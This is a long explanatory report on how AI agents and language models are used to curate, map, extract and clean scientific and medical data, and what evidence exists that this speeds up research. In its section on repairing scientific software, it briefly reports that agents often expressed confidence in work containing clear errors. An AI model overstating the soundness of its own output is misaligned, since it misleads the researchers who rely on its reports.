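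The strongest result came on 1 December from Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. They trained a language model on more than 564 million single-cell profiles, then on ten datasets covering 15,905 drugs, genetic changes and other disturbances. They compared the model with eight other methods in 32 settings absent from its training data.

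| Method | Share of the achievable signal recovered |
|---|---|
| CellGemma | 49% |
| Average response of the cell population | 33% |
| Best earlier model with similarly broad coverage | 31% |

CellGemma was the only model with broad coverage to beat the average. Researchers also used it to predict which of 15,000 compounds would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognize. In laboratory tests, some of the compounds increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines.

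It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from having more prepared data, because the team also changed what the model learns. CellGemma predicts how a cell's response differs from the average, rather than the whole response, so it doesn't use its capacity on changes that nearly every treatment causes. The best earlier model may have had less data, a worse design or both.

Researchers could measure the effect of label quality by training one model on the same cells three times, with the original labels, agents' labels and experts' labels. They could then measure the effect of quantity by training that model on 50, 100 and 500 million cells. Until someone does this at the current scale, the main evidence that automated curation has improved virtual cells is timing. A corpus of 564 million profiles is six times the size of the CELLxGENE collection described above, so assembling it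 by hand would have been very expensive.

Organizations that built the large collections are also paying for new experiments, which provide data that cleaning the archives more efficiently can't. Arc Institute has announced a multi-million-dollar project with Biohub, the organization behind CELLxGENE, and the company Tahoe Therapeutics to produce the largest dataset of perturbed cells for these models. An earlier Tahoe dataset already covers 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines and about 60,000 drug-cell combinations. Ambrose Carr, Biohub's head of data science, writes that new experiments are needed because biology has no equivalent of the internet's text for models to learn from.

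### The PerturbAI brain study

New experiments can also reduce the need for harmonization. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* announced a collaboration with Scripps Research, a biomedical institute, and PerturbAI, a biotechnology company. Their agents analysed data from a single large experiment, so they didn't have to reconcile labels from hundreds of laboratories.

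*Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* describes an experiment in which scientists used viruses to carry gene-editing instructions into the brains of mice, switching off different genes in different cells. They then sequenced 7.7 million nuclei to find out what changed. The work focused on 1,947 genes linked to disorders of brain development.

EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that 1,946 AI agents produced their findings in 32 minutes, starting from existing results. Scientists had already done most of the preparation. They had counted the RNA, worked out which gene each cell had lost, and used a program called MapMyCells to identify the cell types and brain regions.

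These steps can discard a lot of data. *In vivo multiomic Perturb-seq with enhanced nuclear gRNA capture* describes a smaller experiment of the same kind that produced 84,887 high-quality nuclei. Only 45 percent of these carried exactly one identifiable editing instruction, leaving 38,401 for the main analysis. The large experiment may have lost a different share, but its data needed the same kind of sorting before anyone could interpret them.

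The agents mainly interpreted results. They examined how cells responded to each change, searched the literature for explanations and combined what they found into a map of possible mechanisms. PerturbAI estimates that people doing these tasks one after another would have needed months to a year. 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026) notes that this is the company's estimate and not a comparison with a human team.

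Much of the speed came from running the agents in parallel. If all 1,946 worked for the full 32 minutes, a single agent would have needed about 1,040 hours, or 43 days, to do the same work. The agents could work on different parts of the results without first agreeing on what the columns meant, because the data were already consistent.

In a blind comparison, biologists preferred the combined system's explanations to a single agent's 75 percent of the time. They judged novelty, evidence and whether an idea deserved follow-up, but laboratory tests are still needed to check whether the ideas are true. The experiment took months and the collaboration had lasted about a year, so the 32 minutes were a very small part of the project.

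### Information that nobody recorded

No model can restore metadata that a laboratory never wrote down and that left no trace in the data. If an SRA record doesn't say what medicines a donor was taking, how long the tissue sat at room temperature or which samples the team processed on the same day, an agent can only guess, and the people who knew may have forgotten or left the laboratory.

Analysts can recover some missing labels from gene activity. Cells from male mammals normally show activity from genes on the Y chromosome, so the counts usually reveal a donor's sex. Patterns of gene activity also reveal the tissue and the broad cell type. But labels inferred this way can make later research circular. If a model labels cells as "inflamed" because certain genes are active, a study that uses those labels will find that the same genes are active in inflammation. A database should therefore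 mark which labels came from the laboratory and which came from a model.

The data themselves may also be missing. *Omics data discovery agents* explains that researchers often don't deposit their processed measurements, the most immediately useful form of the data. When a paper offers data "upon request", the reply is often incomplete, or the files have disappeared because someone left or the storage ran out. If the raw fragments are in an archive, agents can at least recount them. If neither version survives, researchers can only repeat the experiment.

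Agents could prevent some of these losses by checking records when scientists submit them. An agent that noticed a missing donor age or an ambiguous "control" label could ask the person who ran the experiment that week, so that later users would not have to guess. This would not help with the hundreds of thousands of datasets already in the archives.

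## What has it changed in medicine, chemistry and the social sciences?

Language models have roughly halved the time hospital staff need to translate local codes into standard ones. They can also screen research papers and extract the results in days instead of months. But faster preparation doesn't help researchers who are waiting for permission to use the data. One London team waited 22 months for permission to reuse heart-disease records that it already held. In the social sciences, some researchers now have agents write their data code, but no one has yet properly measured how much preparation time this saves.

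### Mapping hospital codes to OMOP

Nearly every hospital has its own names for laboratory tests. In *ArcMAP*, Cronin, Wiper and colleagues (2026) list 48 names for one creatinine test in the records of five NHS hospitals, including "creatinine level blood" and "ue lft bone hitl crea".

Many hospitals deal with this by converting their records to the OMOP common data model, named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership. The model specifies which tables a database should contain and which standard terms it should use. Converting laboratory A's table from the glucose example would take two steps:

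1. **Moving the data into standard tables.** Ruth Adeyemi's birth date goes into a table of people, her glucose result into a table of measurements and her diagnosis into a table of conditions.
2. **Mapping the terms.** Each local code gets the number of a standard concept. "GLU" becomes the concept for fasting glucose, once the laboratory confirms that its patients had fasted, and "NIDDM" becomes the concept for type 2 diabetes.

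Once several hospitals have done this, a researcher can run the same program on all their databases. The standard terms come from existing lists, such as LOINC for laboratory tests and SNOMED CT for general clinical terms. The second step is slow because a specialist traditionally looks up each local term by hand, and SNOMED CT alone has 368,285 active concepts.

In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared people and an agent on this step. They used 2,261 notes by doctors at Seoul National University Hospital, most only a word or two long. A typical note, "ESKD on NIPD", describes a patient with kidney failure who is on dialysis. The agent translated any Korean into English, expanded the abbreviations and listed 20 likely SNOMED CT concepts. Three health information managers mapped all the notes without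 the agent, then mapped them again about four months later with its list.

| | First concept correct | Share of needed concepts found | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 83.7% | 63.2% | 59.2 hours |
| Agent alone | 70.1% | 62.0% | 7.2 hours |
| People with the agent | 86.8% | 67.4% | 27.3 hours |

The 27.3 hours include the agent's computing time, so each person's own work fell by about two-thirds, to 20.1 hours. The true saving may be somewhat different, because the managers estimated their hours in the first round, while software recorded them in the second, and because they had seen the notes before. The agent used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model.

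The results in the second column are weaker than those in the first. About half the notes needed more than one concept, and even people with the agent's help found only two-thirds of the concepts needed.

The managers also agreed with each other less when they used the agent, with the overlap between their choices falling from 0.92 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the longer list, which offered several valid concepts for the same note. This is still a problem for harmonization, because a researcher who searches for one valid concept may miss patients whose records contain another.

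### Reusing mappings from other hospitals

A hospital can save more time if another hospital has already mapped the same terms. In *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a system from Kakao Healthcare on four South Korean hospital networks. For surgical terms at Ewha Womans University Medical Center, the system's first suggestion was correct 64.9 percent of the time. When the system could also use the other networks' mappings, accuracy rose to 98.5 percent. At Kyung Hee University Medical Center, the same change raised accuracy only from 59.7 to 65.1 percent.

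The difference probably arose because Ewha shared a medical-records system with another network in the study. Nearly all of Ewha's surgical terms matched ones that people had already mapped, so a simple lookup was enough.

Kakao Healthcare reports that its tool cut the average time per term from 10 minutes to 2.4, and that hospitals have used it on 189,455 terms. If the company's averages hold across all those terms, they would take one person roughly four years of full-time work with the tool, compared with 17 years without it.

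Cronin and colleagues used a small language model to match hospitals' local names to standard ones by comparing them. Before any training on the hospitals' data, its first suggestion was right for 37.0 percent of laboratory tests. Training on mappings by experts raised this to 91.6 percent, but only to 73.5 percent for a new hospital, whose names were absent from the training data. Drug names were much easier, with 92.9 percent right before this training, because hospitals usually write them out in full.

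In half-hour sessions, one specialist handled an average of 64.6 laboratory names with the tool and 31.7 with a spreadsheet. The specialist marked about a fifth of the names in the tool sessions as irrelevant, and counting these inflates the tool's advantage. Without them, the specialist mapped about 52 names per session with the tool, still 1.6 times as many as with the spreadsheet.

The specialist handled 646 names and skipped 532 across ten sessions. Some of the skipped names were outside the current project, but others needed information from the hospital. For example, nobody could tell from "RATIO_600_61" which ratio the test measured.

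### Errors in medical mapping

Models do badly when they have to recall codes from memory. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, models supplied codes for studies of drugs' effects, and only 113 of 477 answers matched the experts' lists. In nearly three-quarters of the failures, the model left out codes the experts included. Another 17 percent used the wrong coding system.

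One remedy is to let the model search the official list of codes. The agent in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) looks up candidate concepts in OMOP's vocabulary service before choosing one. This prevents invented codes and can correct the choice of coding system. But only 5 of the 364 failures in the drug study were malformed or non-existent codes. The main problem was missing codes, so a lookup would also have to help the model find those.

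Similar wording can also mislead a search. "APGAR score minute 1" is a newborn's health score one minute after birth, while "10 min APGAR score of 1" is a dangerously low score at ten minutes. *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare* describes a system in which a search program proposes matches and a language model checks each one. The model agreed with an expert on 78 to 92 percent of matches, depending on the dataset and the search method.

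Hospital data can become useful before every term is mapped. *Transforming Primary Care Data Into the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* reports that mapping 170 of 2,312 laboratory-test names covered 88.1 percent of the test records. People can map a list that short by hand. Language models are most useful for the thousands of rare names that a hospital would otherwise leave out, but those names also have the fewest records to check a match against.

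A language-based model mapped about 85 percent of terms at Israel's largest hospital network with an accuracy above 90 percent, according to *Kineret*. Specialists such as pharmacists mapped the rest.

### Waiting for permission

Medical researchers often spend far longer waiting for records than mapping them. *The Road to Hell Winds On* (Taylor, Pagel and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of children and adults born with heart defects, both of which combined national datasets in England. The researchers waited two and a half years for the first study's data.

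The second study reused that dataset and added two others. The team expected this to be simpler but had to start the approval process again, with 44 documents for 12 regulators. Permission to reuse the existing data took 22 months, and the additional data took another 18. By comparison, the agent in Seoul saved each manager about 39 hours, or one working week.

Language models could probably help with some of the paperwork, because the forms ask for much the same information in slightly different words. But they can't shorten a regulator's queue. For a later study, the team waited six months just for a case officer. Data errors had also delayed the team's earlier research on heart defects. Three of nine data extracts lacked requested fields or details, and the corrected versions took 4 to 17 months to arrive. An automatic check could have found the gaps on the first day, but the team would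 still have waited for the corrections.

The team will eventually have to destroy its combined dataset, so later researchers will need to prepare the data again. The team is publishing its processing code to make that easier, but those researchers will still need their own permission.

Privacy rules also restrict which models a hospital can use. The Seoul agent sends text to an outside company's model for translation, and Lee and colleagues note that hospitals required to keep patient data on their own computers would need a local model. Cronin and colleagues' small model can run on an ordinary computer once trained.

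OMOP can reduce some of the delay, because researchers can send a program to each hospital and receive only the results. In a European pilot described in *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance*, approval and access took 1 to 4 months through DARWIN EU, the European Medicines Agency's network of OMOP databases, and 1 to 12 months through the pilot's other data providers. Mapping the data in advance may therefore speed up access too, although the institutions and their rules also differed.

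Other European researchers have had less success. *Genomic data sharing in research across Europe* reports that most sites in one project had still not made their data available after more than two years. Britain is trying to simplify access with its Health Data Research Service, which launched in July, according to BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026). The House of Lords Library expected the service's first elements by the end of 2026, so it is too early to know how much time the service will save.

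### Systematic reviews

Permission is less of an obstacle when the data are in published papers. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, using rules set in advance. Two people usually screen each title and abstract independently, then read the remaining papers in full and copy the results into a table. In 2017 Rohit Borah and colleagues found that reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication.

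In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models for both screening and data extraction. They compared it with pairs of human reviewers:

| | otto-SR | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracted data correct | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Suppose a search returns 5,000 papers, of which 50 are relevant. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about two of the relevant papers, and the human reviewers would miss about nine. Each would wrongly keep about 100 irrelevant papers.

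Cao and colleagues also used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organization known for careful medical reviews. The system took two days to do work that they estimate would have taken one person about 12 years. It typically found two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

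These results are impressive, but the 12-year figure is an estimate, and the developers ran the comparison themselves. The human scores also depend on which reviewers the developers recruited, since an experienced Cochrane team might miss fewer studies.

At 93.1 percent accuracy, about one value in 14 is wrong, so a review of 20 studies with ten values each would contain about 14 errors. If one of those errors swapped the treated and untreated groups in a large trial, it could reverse the review's conclusion. Reviewers could reduce this risk with little effort by checking the few trials that contribute most to the result. They would still have to judge whether the trials are similar enough to combine.

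### Properties of materials

Chemists and materials scientists also publish many of their measurements in ordinary text, which makes them hard to analyse together. A researcher looking for a heat-resistant alloy may have to read hundreds of papers to build a table of alloys and their melting points.

In 2024 Maciej Polak and Dane Morgan presented ChatExtract, a method that has a language model build such tables through a fixed series of questions:

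1. The model decides whether a sentence contains a value for the property.
2. If it does, the model reads the sentence together with the one before it and the paper's title, which often name the material.
3. The model extracts the material, the value and the unit.
4. For sentences with several values, follow-up questions ask whether each answer is really in the text and allow the model to change its mind.

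Polak and Morgan used GPT-4 to build a table of critical cooling rates, or how fast a molten metal must cool to become a glass. The method found 83.6 percent of the values in the text, and 91.6 percent of the values it returned were correct. If the papers contained 1,000 values, the table would have about 913 entries, 77 of them wrong, and would lack 164 of the values in the papers.

Such errors may have little effect on an average, but they are a bigger problem in a search for the best material, because a misplaced decimal point can put an ordinary metal at the top of the list. Checking the top 20 entries against the original papers would catch most of these errors, but it would miss a good material whose value the model recorded as too low.

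Later systems read whole papers, including tables. In 2025 Subham Ghosh and Abhishek Tewari used agents to extract 27,822 records from about 10,000 papers on materials that turn heat into electricity. On 50 papers they had checked by hand, their best model had an F1 score of about 91 for thermoelectric properties and 82 for descriptions of the material's structure. Values that appear only in graphs are still harder to extract, and many publishers restrict automated access to full papers.

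The best-known claim about speed comes from Google DeepMind. *A new golden age of discovery* (Griffin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company's science team used the Gemini model to find and extract specific data from "the most relevant subset of 200,000 papers, within a day". A person who spent one minute on each of 200,000 abstracts would need over 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. But the model extracted data only from the relevant papers, and the report gives no accuracy figure. The example is good evidence that models can search a large literature quickly, but it doesn't show that the resulting dataset was reliable.

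### Archives and social-science data

Economic historians often start with photographs of handwritten or printed records. In 2025 Gavin Greif, Niclas Griesshaber and Robin Greif tested how well language models that can read images transcribe German city directories from 1754 to 1870. When the model received both the image and a conventional program's transcription to correct, it got fewer than 1 percent of characters wrong. If errors were independent, a 1 percent error rate would still put a mistake in about a tenth of ten-letter surnames.

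Linking people across records is harder than transcribing the records. A researcher who wants to compare fathers' and sons' incomes may need to find a boy from one census in another taken 30 years later, when thousands of men share his name. In 2020 Martha Bailey and colleagues found that trained reviewers rejected 15 to 37 percent of the links made by widely used programs. False links make sons' incomes appear less closely related to their fathers' than they are, because some of the paired men are not father and son. A language model can recognize that "Wm" means William, but it can't choose between two men called William Smith if the records contain nothing else to distinguish them.

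Modern administrative records present the same permission problems as hospital records. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* describes a follow-up of 859 people from the families of women in two medical trials. The researchers made 23 data requests to eight agencies. Seven agencies agreed, but New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development declined because it lacked the capacity to do the work.

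Once social scientists have a dataset, a coding agent can do much of the remaining work. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, writes that Claude Code can examine a dataset, clean it "as needed", run the statistical models and save tables for publication. Delegating this work may hide decisions that affect the result. For example, an agent might drop everyone whose income is missing, which could remove more poor people than rich ones.

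Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 researchers. Although 81 percent had used AI in their research, only 20 percent regularly used coding agents. That share ranged from 39 percent in economics to 4 percent in education. Among the agent users, 97 percent used AI to write code for analysing data.

The agent users reported posting about 75 percent more working papers than others in the same field and career stage, but they didn't submit more papers to journals. They may already have been more productive before they adopted agents. The survey used access to Claude to recruit respondents, who were therefore probably more interested in AI than most social scientists. The survey didn't measure how long they spent preparing data, so it can't show whether faster cleaning contributed to the extra papers.

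### Repairing the software that processes data

Researchers also lose time when the programs that prepare their data are slow or don't run. In *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues cite a test of more than 9,000 published scripts in R, a statistical programming language. In a clean computing environment, 74 percent failed on the first run, and 56 percent still failed after automatic repairs.

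Li and colleagues collected eight projects in which researchers used agents to repair or rewrite scientific software, mostly in biology. OpenAI published the collection in July 2026. The largest gain in data preparation came from RustQC, which checks the quality of sequenced RNA. It replaces 15 programs that each read the same large file. On a file of 186 million RNA fragments, it cut the total running time from 15 hours 34 minutes to 14 minutes 54 seconds and produced equivalent numbers.

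The faster version saved computing time but may not have saved researchers as much, because a laboratory could already run the old programs overnight or several at once. It helps most when researchers have thousands of files or need to repeat the checks after finding a mistake.

These projects had an important advantage over hospital mapping because the researchers could compare the new output with the old program's. Checking still took up much of their time. An agent that extended a statistics package produced plausible but wrong results. In another project, a faulty test led the agent to change correct code. According to OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a summary of the collection, agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors.

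The people who did the projects reported their own results, and Li and colleagues didn't choose a representative sample, so we can't tell how often such repairs fail. If rewriting a program takes little effort, a field could also end up with several versions of it and too few people to maintain any of them. The developers of one quality-control program avoided this by adding the improvements from their rewrite to the original, which became three times faster.

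### Which fields gain most

The time that automation can save depends on whether researchers can get the data and how consistently the data are labelled:

| Data | Access | Labels | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published trials and materials papers | Often quick, if the library subscribes | Inconsistent | Large savings in both labour and waiting time |
| Hospital records | Often takes months or years | Inconsistent | Large savings in labour, small savings in waiting time |
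| Historical archives | Quick once photographed | Inconsistent | Large savings in transcription, smaller ones in linking |
| Crystal structures | Quick | Mostly standard | Small savings |

Crystallographers, who work out how atoms are arranged in solids, have had a common file format since the early 1990s. Their software writes the measurements into named fields, and journals commonly require the file. This leaves little for a language model to relabel, although it could still extract structures from papers that predate the format.

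Hospital scanners save images in the standard DICOM format, but the diagnosis is often in a separate report written in ordinary language. A researcher who wants to compare scans of healthy and sick patients has to extract the diagnoses from those reports first. Radiology can therefore gain a lot from language models even though its scanners already produce standard files.

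## Has research become faster since AI took on data work?

Many research tasks have probably become faster, but there is little direct evidence that better data preparation is the reason, or that whole studies finish sooner. Scientists in a 2026 survey said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. They spend part of that time checking its output, and many say experiments and other late steps hold them up more than before.

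### Seven hours a week

The survey is part of *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study draws on three sources:

- about 15 million anonymized interactions with Gemini, Google's language model
- an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models, which do one scientific job such as predicting the shape of a protein
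- a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain

Only the survey measures time. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they use AI every day. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on research.

Seven hours is about 13 percent of a 52-hour week. The scientists were counting everything they use AI for, including reading papers, drafting text and writing code. So although seven hours falls within the three to nine that a professor probably spends preparing data, it doesn't mean that AI has taken over that work.

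The average for all scientists is probably lower. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. About 93 percent of the sample used AI at least sometimes. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* reports that 58 percent of researchers in a 2025 global survey used AI tools in their work, up from 37 percent in 2024. Use has grown since then, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

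### Hours spent checking

Among the scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking keeps 5.25 hours.

| Share of saved time spent checking | Share of scientists | Hours left out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth or less | 11% | 6.3 or more |
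| More than a tenth, up to a quarter | 43% | 5.25 to 6.3 |
| More than a quarter | 46% | Less than 5.25 |

If each group saves seven hours on average, an average of 3.0 to 5.9 hours remains after checking. The range is wide because someone in the last group might use anywhere from 30 percent to all of the saved time on checks. Some scientists may already have subtracted checking time when they estimated their savings, in which case this calculation subtracts it twice.

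*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spend the largest share of the time AI saves them on verification. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's lead authors, told Hall that formal rules can determine whether a mathematical proof is correct, but checking a protein's predicted function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system.

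Prepared data are usually easier to check than a predicted protein function, but people still have to do some of the work. In the Seoul hospital study, the managers still spent about a third as long choosing and checking concepts from the agent's list as they had spent mapping by hand.

Users of ChatGPT report a similar burden. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan for researchers. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, and they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. These follow-ups measure checking imperfectly, because asking for a shorter paragraph counts as one, while comparing a table with the original file is not recorded in the chat.

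In a survey of people on the same plan, 45.4 percent named the time needed to check and correct output, making it the most common difficulty, according to 凤凰网's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026).

### Why people misjudge the time they save

The scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that AI makes them about 1.9 times as fast at work of the same quality. They put the speedup at 2.83 times for writing research software and 1.35 times for research administration, the lowest of eight activities. At those rates, a programming task that would take ten hours without AI takes about three and a half, and ten hours of administration takes about seven and a half.

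This estimate is compatible with the Google and MIT survey. If the factor of 1.9 applies to the work scientists do with AI, someone who uses AI for eight hours a week saves about seven hours. But both surveys depend on people's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI, which can be badly wrong.

In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested such estimates in a trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20 percent faster. The AI tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because improvements in the tools don't help people judge how long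 a task would have taken without AI.

Time savings are particularly hard to estimate when AI leads people to do extra work. Suppose a researcher has an agent prepare a dataset in 20 ways, which would have taken two weeks by hand. Without the agent, the researcher would have prepared one version in half a day, so the project finishes at most half a day sooner, though the researcher may reasonably feel that the agent saved two weeks. The extra versions may make the result more reliable.

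Researchers who save time can also create work for others. A scientist may draft a paper in half the time but leave an error that a colleague then spends an afternoon finding. A survey of the scientist would record the time saved but not the colleague's extra work.

Self-reports are more useful for comparing tasks. If someone exaggerates every saving by the same proportion, software will still show a larger saving than administration. A gap as large as the one between 2.83 and 1.35 is therefore probably real, even if both figures are too high. Neither survey gives a separate figure for cleaning or combining data.

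### What scientists ask AI to do

Anthropic's study of how scientists use Claude draws on usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. It covers 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. A language model assigned each session to a research task without showing the researchers the session's contents. The table compares the results with SciNet's estimates of how scientists divide their research time. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and the Claude column covers its general products for chat and office work.

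| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data analysis and data gathering together account for about half of the sessions, so scientists bring a lot of data work to Claude. But these are the same broad categories as in SciNet's time shares, and they don't show how much of that work is preparation. For example, if a researcher asks Claude Code to merge two tables and then run a regression, the whole session counts as one task.

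A count of sessions labelled as data cleaning would help, but it would be rough because the model can mislabel sessions. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, the model chose the right scientific field for 83 percent but the right task for only 69 percent, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*.

The sample also leaves out some of the largest data-preparation jobs. It includes only people on individual plans, not hospitals and companies with accounts for their whole organization. It also excludes Claude Code sessions started by a program. If the health agency with 5,000 disease labels wrote a script to send them to Claude Code, none of those requests would be counted. The true share of data preparation could therefore be higher than the share in the table.

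Computer scientists are overrepresented in the Claude Code sessions, making up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but accounting for 32.7 percent of the sessions. The high figure for data analysis may partly reflect their habits, and chemists may not use the agent in the same way.

In OpenAI's records, reading made up 28 percent of the average scientist's research messages and writing made up 27 percent. An earlier OpenAI report found that most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communication, while the smallest share used it for analysis and calculations, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026).

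Some of the difference arises because OpenAI counted messages and Anthropic counted sessions. A scientist may send 20 messages while discussing one paper, but only one to have an agent clean a folder of files for an hour, so counting messages understates the agent's work. OpenAI's study was also limited to seven fields in the natural sciences, mathematics, computing and engineering. It left out medicine and the social sciences, where researchers often have to reconcile records from different institutions.

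Even complete records of language-model use would miss some automated data work. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use Gemini mostly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and rely on specialized models for tasks such as classifying and generating data. A biologist who uses a specialized model to label cell types, for example, has automated part of the data preparation without using a chatbot.

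None of these records shows how much time a session saved. A session that replaced a five-minute search counts the same as one that replaced a week of data cleaning. Anthropic's report also models how much AI could accelerate research, but those figures are scenarios rather than measured speedups.

### Timed studies of data preparation

Randomized studies of data preparation itself are rare. In 2024 Boston Consulting Group reported one with more than 480 of its consultants, who were not data scientists. One task was to write a program that cleaned and merged datasets. Consultants who could use ChatGPT averaged 86 percent of the company's data scientists' score, 49 percentage points more than consultants without it.

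The experiment is good evidence that a language model lets people prepare data they otherwise couldn't, and the models have improved a lot since. This could matter a great deal to a biologist who would otherwise wait weeks for a colleague who can program. But the experiment is weaker evidence about bioinformaticians, who can already write programs to prepare data. It also used a set exercise, so nobody had to work out what an unlabelled column meant or ask another hospital for a missing file.

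The hospital studies come closer to real work. The Seoul study and the test of Cronin and colleagues' tool both found large time savings, but the first timed only three people and the second only one. Neither measured whether any medical research finished sooner.

Evidence from whole projects is weaker. Prima Mente had no comparison group that prepared the same studies by hand. Social scientists who use coding agents write more working papers than other researchers, but this may be partly because they were already more productive, especially since they started only about 10 percent more empirical projects.

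Anthropic is running a randomized experiment that gives some social scientists access to Claude Code. Random assignment should remove this problem, because productive researchers will be about as likely to be in one group as in the other. Anthropic has not yet published the results, which will show the effect of Claude Code on all the work people use it for. To isolate its effect on data preparation, the experiment would also need a group that could use it only for that.

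Organizations that curate data could run a simpler test by randomly choosing whether to prepare each new dataset with an agent or without one. The curator would record the hours spent, and a colleague would check the result for errors. After a few hundred datasets, the organization would know how much labour the agent saved and whether the data got worse. Recording when users received each dataset would also show whether the saved labour shortened their wait.

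Such experiments may become harder to run as people get used to AI. When METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, some developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so leaving them out makes AI's benefit look smaller than it is.

### More code than finished software

Programming is a useful comparison because companies automatically record each code change and release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled. The share of changes that the firm later reversed didn't rise, so the extra code apparently wasn't much worse.

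That result is more convincing than a survey, but the order may explain part of it. Developers who know that their employer is counting changes can work longer hours or split one large change into two, so an increase in the count may not mean an equal increase in useful software.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads didn't rise to match either, so users may not have wanted much of the additional software.

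Some of the extra code may have improved existing products, which a count of releases doesn't measure. But the gap most likely exists because writing code is only one part of producing software. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and make sure everything works together.

A cleaned dataset, like a code change, is useful only if someone turns it into a finished result. A laboratory that prepares twice as many datasets could still publish the same number of studies if nobody has time to interpret the extra data. The comparison isn't exact, since a public dataset can help other laboratories even if its creators never publish a study. Similarly, OpenAI's staff write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that overall progress probably won't keep up with those counts.

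### A growing queue for the laboratory

If the early steps of research become faster while experiments don't, work should pile up before the experiments. A survey of scientists by Codreanu and colleagues found signs of this. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

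Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 promising hypotheses a year and can test ten, so its backlog grows by two a year. If AI helps it think of 24 and it can still test only ten, the backlog grows by 14 a year, but the laboratory makes no more discoveries unless it gets better at choosing which ideas to test. If it can also test 15, the backlog grows by nine a year, still faster than before, even though the laboratory tests 50 percent more ideas. A growing backlog therefore shows that ideas are arriving faster than they can be tested, but not that research as a whole has failed to speed up.

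Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the extra ideas, though many of the hypotheses seemed worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work. If so, a laboratory might finish more studies a year but learn less from each.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. The survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI, and a bottleneck can move for other reasons, such as a cut in funding for experiments. Even if AI is responsible, the cause may not be faster data preparation, since faster reading, coding and idea generation would also leave more work waiting for the laboratory.

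More than half of the scientists didn't report a move downstream. Some may have been waiting for experiments all along, as Blekhman would expect, and others may still be waiting for data. "Data collection" is a broad category that researchers might choose whether they need hospital records or blood samples.

Robots could shorten the wait for some experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers.

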